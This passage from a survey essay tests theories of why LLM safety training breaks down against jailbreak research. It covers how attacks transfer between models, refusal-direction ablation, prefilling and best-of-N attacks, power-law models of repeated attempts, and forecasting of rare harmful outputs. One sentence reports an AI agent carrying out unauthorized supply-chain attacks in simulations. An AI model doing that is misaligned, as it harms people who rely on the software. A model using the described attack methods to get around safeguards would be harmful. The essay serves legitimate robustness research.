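Shallow learning explains more of this evidence than HOT does. It explains why refusals and an arbitrary sentence behave similarly, why the model can still recognize what is harmful, and why the damage is easy to repair. HOT requires that better protection against some disturbances make the model more sensitive to others, but most of the experiments that added safety training found less sensitivity afterward. The results from models with 256 added examples and the faster decline of heavily trained models still support HOT. A stronger test would be to teach a model refusals and an unrelated habit from equal amounts of data, vary that amount,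 and compare how well each survives the same disturbances.

### Redundancy and its cost

Engineers usually deal with a single point of failure by adding backups. Coalson and Hong describe current models as "fail-open" because they give a harmful answer when one part fails. In a "fail-closed" system, the remaining parts would still produce a refusal. To build one, they trained each model in ten rounds. In each round, they identified a direction that refusal depended on, blocked it and all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them.

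The table gives averages for five models of between 2 and 14 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success across six jailbreaks | 28.4% | 1.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, both kinds | 95.4% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary harmless requests answered | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Harmless requests answered that resemble harmful ones | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy on general tests | 63.4% | 62.9% |

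Almost all of the loss in helpfulness was on harmless requests that look dangerous, and it varied a good deal between models. Llama2-7B answered 46% of these requests after the training, down from 72%, while Qwen2.5-14B answered slightly more than before. The training took little compute, since each round used only about 10,000 examples.

The best competing defense had a similar attack success rate (2.1%), but its models answered only 78% of harmless requests. Redundancy therefore improved the balance between safety and usefulness more than it improved safety alone.

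One comparison shows that the backups work independently. When the researchers removed all ten directions from the trained Llama3-8B, harmful answers rose only from zero to 1%. They also trained a version in which each round blocked only the latest direction. This version also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but they depended on one another and provided no redundancy, so removing all ten raised harmful answers to 97%.

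Reasoning models may already have some redundancy. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that these models' refusals depend on both their internal activity and their written reasoning. Changing the internal activity has less effect on refusals when the written reasoning stays the same.

Fail-closed training made the models over-refuse, but it improved their protection against direct harmful requests, with failures falling from at most 2.5% to zero. Such a small trade-off is hard to reconcile with a highly optimized starting point, since protecting an optimal forest against gaps in its firebreaks reduces its timber yield. Standard safety training had evidently left room for a much better design.

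The new design still has weak points. An attack that could try 7,200 random variations of each request succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama2-7B, down from 98%. Attacks that control the first words of the model's answer still succeeded at least 83% of the time against Llama3-8B, even after the training. The separate pathways may all have to act when the answer begins, which is also where Cao and colleagues found the damage from harmless fine-tuning. If so, adding more pathways earlier in the model would not remove this last shared point of failure.

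## Whether the same attacks work on different models

Whether attacks developed on one model transfer to (also work on) another gives some evidence of where weaknesses come from. Under HOT, weaknesses result from how each developer optimized its own model, so attacks should transfer mainly between models whose developers prepared for similar harms. Attacks should transfer widely if weaknesses instead result from something more general, such as how language models learn from text.

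Shared pretraining data makes both patterns hard to interpret. Developers pretrain on much of the same public text, so two models can have the same abilities and gaps even if their safety training has little in common. A model's overall level of protection also affects the results, because many attacks will work on a poorly protected model, whichever model they were developed on.

### The 2023 attack and later tests

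In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed the computer-optimized attack that Andriushchenko and Flammarion later compared with their past-tense questions. Zou's team optimized the added text on small open models and reported that it also worked on others, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This led many people to believe that such attacks transfer easily, so that anyone with few resources could prepare one on an open model and use it against a commercial one.

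Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They developed attacks on the same three sets of source models from which attacks had transferred well in 2023, then measured how much the added text increased the share of 25 harmful requests that each model answered. Six of the models, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had received safety training by preference optimization, and for all six the average increase was close to zero. Some attacks transferred to three of the other models, but inconsistently.

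The two studies are compatible. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment, they got similar results for four of the original open models. They also found transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but little to GPT-4 and none to Llama2-7B-Chat. They conclude that transfer looked reliable in 2023 because the earlier tests covered a narrower range of models.

Attacks developed on the preference-optimized models didn't transfer consistently either. Text optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. This is surprising under both HOT and incomplete generalization, since the two models come from one developer and presumably had very similar training. But the attacks may have been too weak to transfer. Those developed on the larger model raised its own rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points after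 up to 24 hours of optimization.

By 2026 the original attack had almost stopped working on leading models. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) transferred it to seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded on at most 0.2% of requests. Another older attack succeeded on 0.2% of requests to GPT-5 but on 54.2% of requests to DeepSeek V3.2, so protection against known attacks still varies greatly between developers.

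### Different safety training on the same base model

Meade and colleagues also compared four models built on the same Llama 2 base, which removes most of the differences in pretraining. One was Llama2-7B-Chat, Meta's preference-optimized model. The other three were trained to refuse using only supervised examples. One of these was trained partly on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers, another on a general collection with a few hundred safety examples, and the third on examples a model generated from written guidelines.

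The three fine-tuned models were almost as safe as the preference-optimized ones on ordinary harmful requests, but they were much easier to attack. After 100 steps of optimization, the added text had increased their rates of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points but had not changed Llama2-7B-Chat's. Attacks developed on other models also transferred to some of the fine-tuned models, but hardly ever to Llama2-7B-Chat.

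Shared pretraining therefore can't fully explain which attacks work. The fine-tuned models show something like the HOT pattern, since they are safe on expected requests and vulnerable to unusual ones. But they also had the lighter safety training, and under HOT, the heavily optimized model should be the fragile one.

The training method may not explain the difference. Meade and colleagues trained a small model (1.3 billion parameters) on the same data by both methods, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for preference optimization to work well.

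### Newer attacks

Some newer attacks transfer much more widely. The table shows results from *JailBound* (2026), which developed its attacks on a single open model, and from *ICON* (2026), which tested an attack that takes place over a conversation.

| Study | Model the attack came from | Model attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
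| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.2% |
| | | Gemma 3 | 43.9% |
| *ICON* | Claude 4.5 | GPT-4o | 95.9% |
| | Claude 4.5 | Llama 4 | 92.3% |
| | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | 67.9% |

The second study's rates are so high partly because it transferred only attacks that had already succeeded on the source model. If that model is hard to attack, as Claude seems to be, the attacks that succeed are likely to be unusually strong. Even so, success rates above 90% across three developers are hard to explain by anything specific to one developer's safety training. *ICON* attributes them to weaknesses that language models share.

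*SoK* (2026), a systematic comparison of jailbreaks, found that the most transferable attack it tested succeeded on other models only about 43% of the time on average. The paper suggests that models share regions of their internal representations that safety training hasn't reached, which is roughly what incomplete generalization means.

*Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek R1, and weaker transfer involving OpenAI's o4-mini. This pattern appears to fit HOT's prediction about similar expectations. But similarity can't explain why attacks developed on o4-mini worked better on Qwen2.5-Max than attacks in the other direction, since two models are equally similar in both directions. The paper attributes the difference to stronger overall protection in OpenAI's models.

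### Models with similar internal representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated when an attack that works on one model also works on another. They combined 33 kinds of attack with 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from each of 20 open models. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They measured an attack's strength against a model by its average score over the ten answers, and counted it as successful if the highest score was at least 0.5.

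The researchers measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, and recorded these as pairs. The similarity of models A and B is

m = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

where G_A and G_B are the sets of pairs for the two models. The formula divides the number of pairs that both models share by the number that appear in either. A similarity of 0.42, for example, means that the models agree on about 59 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbors on average.

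The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Transfer was never poor between highly similar models, though it was sometimes good between dissimilar ones. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish between the explanations, because models in the same family tend to share pretraining data and safety training as well as representations.

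Angell and colleagues therefore made some models more similar and checked whether transfer improved. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to about 52,000 harmless requests. They also trained the imitator on its own earlier refusals so that it would keep its ability to refuse. Similarity increased in every pair, with the largest increase from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong against the imitator then succeeded more often against the model it had imitated, whether they came from the original collection or were newly optimized on the imitator.

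The 2023 results may have a similar explanation. Zou and colleagues developed their attacks on open models including Vicuna, which was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. That training taught Vicuna to imitate OpenAI's models, which could be why attacks developed on it worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The imitation experiment is awkward for HOT because the imitator never saw the other model's refusals. If safety training had created the weak points, copying harmless answers should have done little to reproduce them. (Training an imitator on a third model's answers would be a useful control, since it would show whether transfer improves because of the resemblance or merely because of the extra training.)

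Angell and colleagues think their results also count against incomplete generalization as a full explanation. They argue that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent their inputs, not merely a failure of safety training to generalize. But the two ideas are compatible. If training a model to refuse one request also makes it refuse requests it represents similarly, as the experiments on tense and language suggested, then models with similar representations will have gaps in similar places. Angell and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a version of incomplete generalization in which the gaps depend only on which examples each developer left out.

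The transfer evidence modestly favors incomplete generalization over HOT. Some attacks work across many developers' models, imitation of harmless answers improves transfer, and the models with heavier safety training were harder to attack. However, none of these studies varied what developers expected while holding everything else constant. A better test would give two copies of one base model equal amounts of safety training against different harms, then check whether attacks that succeed on one copy also work on the other. HOT predicts that few would. Self-organized criticality fits the existing evidence worse than either explanation, because it gives no reason why an attack's strength against one model should predict its success against another.

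### The effort needed to find a jailbreak

Official testers have instead measured how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many harmful requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found one for every system it had tested. It also describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack.

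Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost any other harm. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about the same research, AISI's Xander Davies said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The resource model predicts this unevenness. Evidence that defenses against other harms had weakened would specifically support HOT, but AISI describes them as improving more slowly.

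More capable models don't seem to be better protected against attacks. In data from a public attack competition, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defenses. Davies says the two main defenses are separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges and additional training of the model itself.

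The evidence from 2026 is harder to compare, because it doesn't use the same measure:

- AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.
- In February, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the number of hours an expert needs may no longer be a good guide to security.
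- OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (measured in equivalent hours on Nvidia's A100 chip) searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.
- Four outside companies tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company's own searches did find new jailbreaks, for which it introduced countermeasures.

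The official record may also become less complete. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not get access to some of the companies' new models, though AISI did examine an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 later that year.

### Separating safety training from filters

The times AISI reports are for whole systems, which usually include more than a safety-trained model. Filters can screen what users send and what the model writes, and developers can block particular attacks after discovering them. A system can therefore become harder to jailbreak even if the model's own safety training generalizes no better. In one series of tests, OpenAI switched off some of its biological safeguards so that AISI could examine parts of the system separately, but the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours reflects the combined effect of all these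 defenses.

OpenAI's recent models allow a cleaner comparison. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company greatly strengthened the filters for GPT-5.6, including classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and then put more work into training the model itself for Astra. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help under a fixed set of jailbreaks, with the production filters turned off.

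| Subject of the request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Without its filters, GPT-5.6 Sol was little better protected than GPT-5.5, and it did worse on high-risk biology. The older models score low partly because OpenAI generated these attacks specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra's improvement is therefore probably smaller against attacks in general.

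HOT predicts that training Astra against known attackers would leave it weaker against unfamiliar ones. But half of the attacks in each test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of the training, and Astra refused more than 90% of all the attacks on every subject. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over a conversation, and OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training. OpenAI chose all of the attackers, so attacks from outsiders might differ more.

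The improvement again came with some over-refusal. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards turned on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol.

Two other findings from 2026 fit HOT better. Hoang and colleagues found that models better at recognizing harmful content were more vulnerable to one class of attack. This may mean that strengthening protection in one place weakens it in another, although training that sharpened this recognition barely changed how often models answered direct harmful requests.

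The other finding is from September, when AISI reported that Astra, acting as an agent in simulations, carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better at respecting restrictions, yet it did worse on this new test from outside the company. But Astra is also much better at hacking than its predecessors, which could explain the increase without any loss of protection.

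## How often rare failures occur and whether they follow a power law

A safety-trained model can give a harmful answer even when nobody is attacking it. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so somebody who sends the same request many times gets many different answers, and one of them may be harmful. Researchers have reported that the success of repeated attempts follows a power law. HOT and SOC both predict power laws, but this result is evidence for them only if its power law has the same kind of cause.

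### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 answers with ordinary randomness. A judge model scored every answer. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

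| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B would look almost equally safe in a test with one answer per request. The number of samples can even change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples.

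Judge errors could account for part of the increase. A judge that randomly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge was more accurate, since it can't have randomly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's safe answers. But it may have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

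Very small failure probabilities matter because so many people use these models. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each query harmfully and receives a million queries a day, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. These failures can occur without an unexpected shock, so they resemble the small fires in Carlson and Doyle's forest model more than a fire that crosses a broken firebreak.

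### Estimating very small probabilities

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation and will usually miss an answer that appears once in a million times. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by partly removing the internal direction that controls refusal, then sampled from that version, which gave harmful answers often enough to study.

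The unsafe version gives harmful answers too often, so the method corrects for this by weighting each one. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimated probability for a request is

Q = (1/k) Σ hᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where k is the number of samples, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and unsafe versions, and hᵢ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

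The estimate becomes unreliable when the two versions are very different, because a few samples then carry most of the weight. To keep the versions similar, the researchers blended the unsafe version with the original or switched to the original after the first few tokens. Importance sampling then needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match ordinary sampling. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

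The researchers then used the method to measure how ordinary rewording affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, with the same meaning and no attempt at a jailbreak. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the most harmful rewording, and Phi-4's rose from about one in a million to 19%.

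Direct sampling confirmed that rewording requests had a large effect. In a test of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

This resembles the hypersensitivity that HOT predicts, but the comparison depends on how we measure sensitivity. A probability of one in a million can increase 100,000-fold, whereas a model that already answers half of all harmful requests can at most double its rate. A well-protected model will therefore tend to look more sensitive when we measure relative increases, whatever the source of its protection. Angell and colleagues didn't test models without safety training, so we can't tell from their results whether that training made the models more sensitive to wording. The rewordings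 were also plain English questions, which developers would surely have expected.

### How repeated attempts produce a power law

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues studied best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that repeatedly makes random changes to a request until one version works. They found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, k. Once most requests have received a harmful answer, this quantity nearly equals the share that have not, or the surviving share, which therefore falls roughly as k^(−b), where b is a positive constant.

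For text attacks on six commercial models, the exponent b ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. With an exponent of 0.3, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to halve the surviving share.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noted that this slow decline is surprising. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If p is 1%, all of 1,000 attempts fail only 0.004% of the time. They did find exponential decline for individual requests, even though the average over all requests followed a power law.

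This happens because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. The easy ones are jailbroken quickly, and after k attempts most of the remaining requests have a chance per attempt below about 1/k. The average therefore declines more and more slowly, at a rate that depends on how many requests have very small probabilities.

The simplest example is a set of requests whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The surviving share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range:

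S(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

The table compares this set with one in which every request has a probability of exactly 50%.

| Attempts | Surviving share, probabilities spread evenly | Surviving share, all probabilities 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 99 | 1% | practically zero |

Both sets have the same average probability, so a test with one attempt per request couldn't distinguish them. After 99 attempts, one request in 100 survives in the first set and almost certainly none in the second.

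Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the surviving share falls as k^(−b) for large numbers of attempts k. The even spread is the case b = 1, where the density is constant. When b is less than 1, as in the jailbreak experiments, the density rises as p approaches zero, so many requests have very small probabilities. The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in attempts requires this kind of distribution.

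The rule explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues found. Llama 3 8B's surviving share fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this was because the attack eventually worked on every request, and no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the decline.

None of this explains why the probabilities have such a distribution. Like the derivation of HOT that Simkin and Roychowdhury criticized, the argument obtains one power law by assuming another. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers deliberately include questions of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to take an interest in results that follow a power law. If so, the exponent may depend as much on the choice of requests as on the model's training.

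Power laws also appear in tasks that don't involve harmful requests. When Pythia models made repeated attempts at 128 math problems, their failures followed power laws with exponents between 0.19 and 0.37. Optimization against harmful requests can't have caused this, so a power law in jailbreak attempts doesn't require such optimization.

### Whether the exponent is constant

A reliable power law would let developers predict the effect of thousands of attempts from a small test. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such predictions by assuming that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This implies a fixed exponent for large numbers of attempts. From 100 samples, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average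 error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argued that the exponent isn't fixed. The paper borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle has to cross an energy barrier to escape from a trap. Here the model's safety training provides the barrier, and a jailbreak crosses it with probability

p = exp(−α − η/T)

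where α is the basic protection for a request, η is an additional barrier that varies with each random change to the request, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. (The probability is capped at 1.)

Each request's effective barrier is the negative natural logarithm of the probability averaged over the random changes. A barrier of 0.72 corresponds to a 49% chance per attempt, and a barrier of 4.40 to a 1.2% chance. Each additional unit divides the chance by about 2.7.

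Biroli found that the barriers of different requests approximately follow a normal distribution, which makes extremely high barriers rarer than a power law would require. So as the number of attempts increases, the surviving share falls faster than a fixed exponent predicts, and the measured exponent should gradually rise.

To test this, Biroli added random noise to the numbers that two Qwen models use to represent the words of a request, and made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. The table shows the exponent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at different numbers of attempts. A fixed power law would give the same exponent throughout each column.

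| Attempts | Exponent, main judge | Exponent, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The barrier model also predicted the results of large attacks better than the method of Feng and colleagues. Biroli fitted it to at most 100 variations of each request, then predicted the share of requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that would survive up to 10,000 attempts. These predictions were typically within a factor of 1.2, while the other method was typically off by a factor of 1.9. Assuming a fixed exponent can therefore make a model seem more resistant to a long attack than it is.

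*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports a more abrupt change, in which prompt injection (inserting adversarial text into a model's input) can turn slow growth in attack success into exponential growth. Biroli suggests that such tests could show an abrupt change because they include few requests. Eventually only the hardest request is left, and its chance of surviving declines exponentially, as it does for any single request. In Biroli's own data, the change to exponential decline came later when the test included more requests. But Biroli tested random noise and scrambled characters, and prompt injection may have a different effect.

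### Uneven barriers before and after training

Biroli also gives estimates for a model before and after instruction and safety training. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the barriers across requests, and the chance per attempt is for a request with an average barrier.

| Model | Noise level | Average barrier | Chance per attempt | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.038 | 0.72 | 49% | 0.32 |
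| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.038 | 4.40 | 1.2% | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.048 | 3.07 | 4.6% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.015 | 2.75 | 6.4% | 1.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.080 | 3.03 | 4.8% | 0.69 |

Biroli tuned the noise separately for the safety-trained models, aiming for a typical chance of failure of 1% to 5% per attempt. This makes comparisons between different families unreliable, because the noise level affects both the average barrier and the spread. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, doubling the noise from 0.024 to 0.048 reduced the spread from 1.60 to 0.54. But the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B had the same noise level, so tuning can't explain the difference between them.

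Training made that model much safer on average, but its protection became much less even across requests. In the base model, requests within one standard deviation of the average had a 35% to 67% chance of success per attempt. In the trained model, the range was 0.2% to 7%, so requests at the top of the range were about 34 times as likely to succeed as those at the bottom.

HOT predicts uneven protection, but so does incomplete generalization, and some unevenness is likely whenever protection improves. A barrier can't be lower than zero, because no attempt has more than a 100% chance of success. The base model's barriers are all fairly close to zero, so they can't differ much. Training that raises some barriers more than others will increase the spread even if it doesn't lower any of them.

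The estimates give no sign that training lowered protection for some requests. If the trained model's barriers follow a normal distribution, a request whose barrier is two standard deviations below the average has a 41% chance of succeeding per attempt, close to the base model's average of 49%. Only about one request in 40 would be more exposed. The least protected requests thus seem to behave much as they did before training, as incomplete generalization predicts. Comparing the two versions request by request would be a better test, because finding that training lowered some barriers would support HOT. HOT also predicts that the highest barriers protect against the requests developers most expected, which Biroli didn't examine.

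Even the size of the increase in spread is uncertain:

- Biroli tested the base model on 100 requests and the trained version on 400, with many more attempts per request.
- The trained version had also learned to follow instructions, which could change its barriers independently of safety training.
- A stricter judge raised the spread for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 0.55 to 1.16 on exactly the same answers.
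- In a human review of that model's answers, only 14% of those that the main judge had flagged were really harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. Biroli used only the main judge for the base model.

Biroli points out that a wide spread in protection helps against very long attacks, because attacks on a few requests with exceptionally high barriers still fail. But this helps only if the attacker needs answers to those particular requests. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can look for the lowest barrier, just as the attacker in the resource model chooses the least protected class.

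### Forecasting the worst case in deployment

Developers would like to know how dangerous the worst query will be among the millions that a model receives after release. Suppose that in testing, one query in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. If later queries come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n queries is this dangerous is

1 − 0.999^n

or 63% for 1,000 queries and more than 99% for 5,000.

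Angell and colleagues used this approach with their 7,725 reworded requests. They estimated the distribution from 30% of them and accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest. But they divided the requests at random, so rewordings of the same original request probably appeared in both groups, which would make prediction easier.

This calculation can't tell developers about queries more dangerous than any in the test. For those, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds, measured as the probability of a harmful answer. For many distributions, the theory implies that at large n

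−ln Q(n) ≈ C n^(−c)

where C and c are constants. Jones and colleagues estimated the constants from the ten most dangerous queries in each test and then extended the line to larger n.

For example, suppose that −ln Q is 8 for the worst query in 100 (about a 0.03% chance of a harmful answer) and 4 for the worst in 1,000 (about 2%). If every tenfold increase in the number of queries continues to halve −ln Q, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 14% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 100,000 a 37% chance. A model could therefore easily pass a test of 1,000 queries and still receive queries after release that are much more likely to produce harmful answers.

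To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their tests of worst-case misuse, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

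They also ran a smaller test with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding. The method also worked for some kinds of misbehavior, such as choosing to seek power in multiple-choice questions, although a model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

Jones and colleagues forecast failures for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, while popular models receive billions. They also assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. HOT concerns the cases where this assumption fails.

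### Numbers of attempts and sizes of failures

The power laws in HOT and SOC describe the size of an event, such as the number of trees that burn or cells that topple. The power laws in jailbreak experiments describe how many attempts it takes to get a harmful answer to a request, or how the most dangerous query changes as the number of queries grows. These experiments count an answer as harmful once it passes the judge's threshold and don't compare how much damage different answers could do, so their power laws don't by themselves support HOT or SOC. Even a power law in the severity of failures would be weak evidence, because Carlson and Doyle placed little weight on that feature.

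Researchers could still use the probabilities to test HOT if they combined them with a measure of harm. HOT predicts that the most damaging failures will come from requests that developers thought unlikely and protected less. If developers instead give the most dangerous requests the strongest protection, as the extra effort on biological misuse suggests, the failures that remain easiest to cause may be relatively minor. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by measuring only how many attempts each request takes to succeed.

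## Whether fewer failures mean worse ones

Safety training might prevent many minor failures but leave the serious ones, as firebreaks do in the forest model, or even make the serious ones worse. That worry combines three different claims:

1. The failures that remain are worse on average.
2. Severe failures make up a larger share of all failures.
3. Severe failures happen more often in absolute terms.

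Suppose that a model without safety training gives 1,000 harmful answers to a set of requests, 900 of them minor and 100 severe. After training, it gives 100 minor ones and 50 severe ones on the same requests. If a minor failure does one unit of harm and a severe one does ten, the average harm per failure rises from 1.9 units to 4, and the severe share of failures rises from 10% to 33%. Both increases occur because training removed a larger share of the minor failures than of the severe ones. But the number of severe failures halves, and total harm falls from 1,900 units to 600. Training would have made the model more dangerous only if the number of severe failures had risen.

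The third claim is also the hardest to support. If training only turned some answers into refusals, severe failures couldn't become more frequent. Training would have to make the model answer dangerous requests it would otherwise have refused, or make its answers to such requests more useful.

### Designing against the worst loss

The large losses in HOT depend on what the designer is trying to achieve. A planter who maximizes average yield treats a fire that burns twice as many trees as exactly twice as bad. Newman and colleagues compare this to a gambler who maximizes total return and is certain to go broke eventually. Their more cautious planter maximizes the average of

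u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

where s is the share of the forest that burns and α sets the attitude to risk. With α = 1, the planter simply maximizes yield. Lower values penalize large fires more heavily, and below zero, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad. At α = −5, a fire that burns 90% of the forest is about 3,200 times as costly as one that burns half of it. For the ordinary planter it is only 1.8 times as costly.

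In their simulations, the average yield was 0.904 for the ordinary planter, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. Yields fell only slightly, and fires that destroyed the entire forest disappeared. Small fires still followed the HOT power law, but at α = −5 the law held over only about a fifth of the range of sizes, and larger fires were much rarer than it predicts. The power law therefore requires a designer who is indifferent to risk.

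Newman and colleagues conjecture that the cautious forest would also lose less to surprises, such as a gap in a firebreak or sparks in unexpected places, because its largest stands are smaller. But they warn that caution could have a larger downside in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's resource model.

In the earlier example with three classes of event, caution turns out to be cheap. Suppose that the designer minimizes the expected square of the loss, so that a loss twice as large counts four times as much. The best design then makes pᵢ/rᵢ³ equal for every class, which gives

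rᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/3)

instead of the square root. The table compares the two designs, each with 14 units to divide.

| Class | Units, ordinary design | Loss per event | Units, cautious design | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9 | 0.111 | 7.7 | 0.130 |
| Occasional | 4 | 0.250 | 4.5 | 0.222 |
| Rare | 1 | 1.000 | 1.8 | 0.560 |
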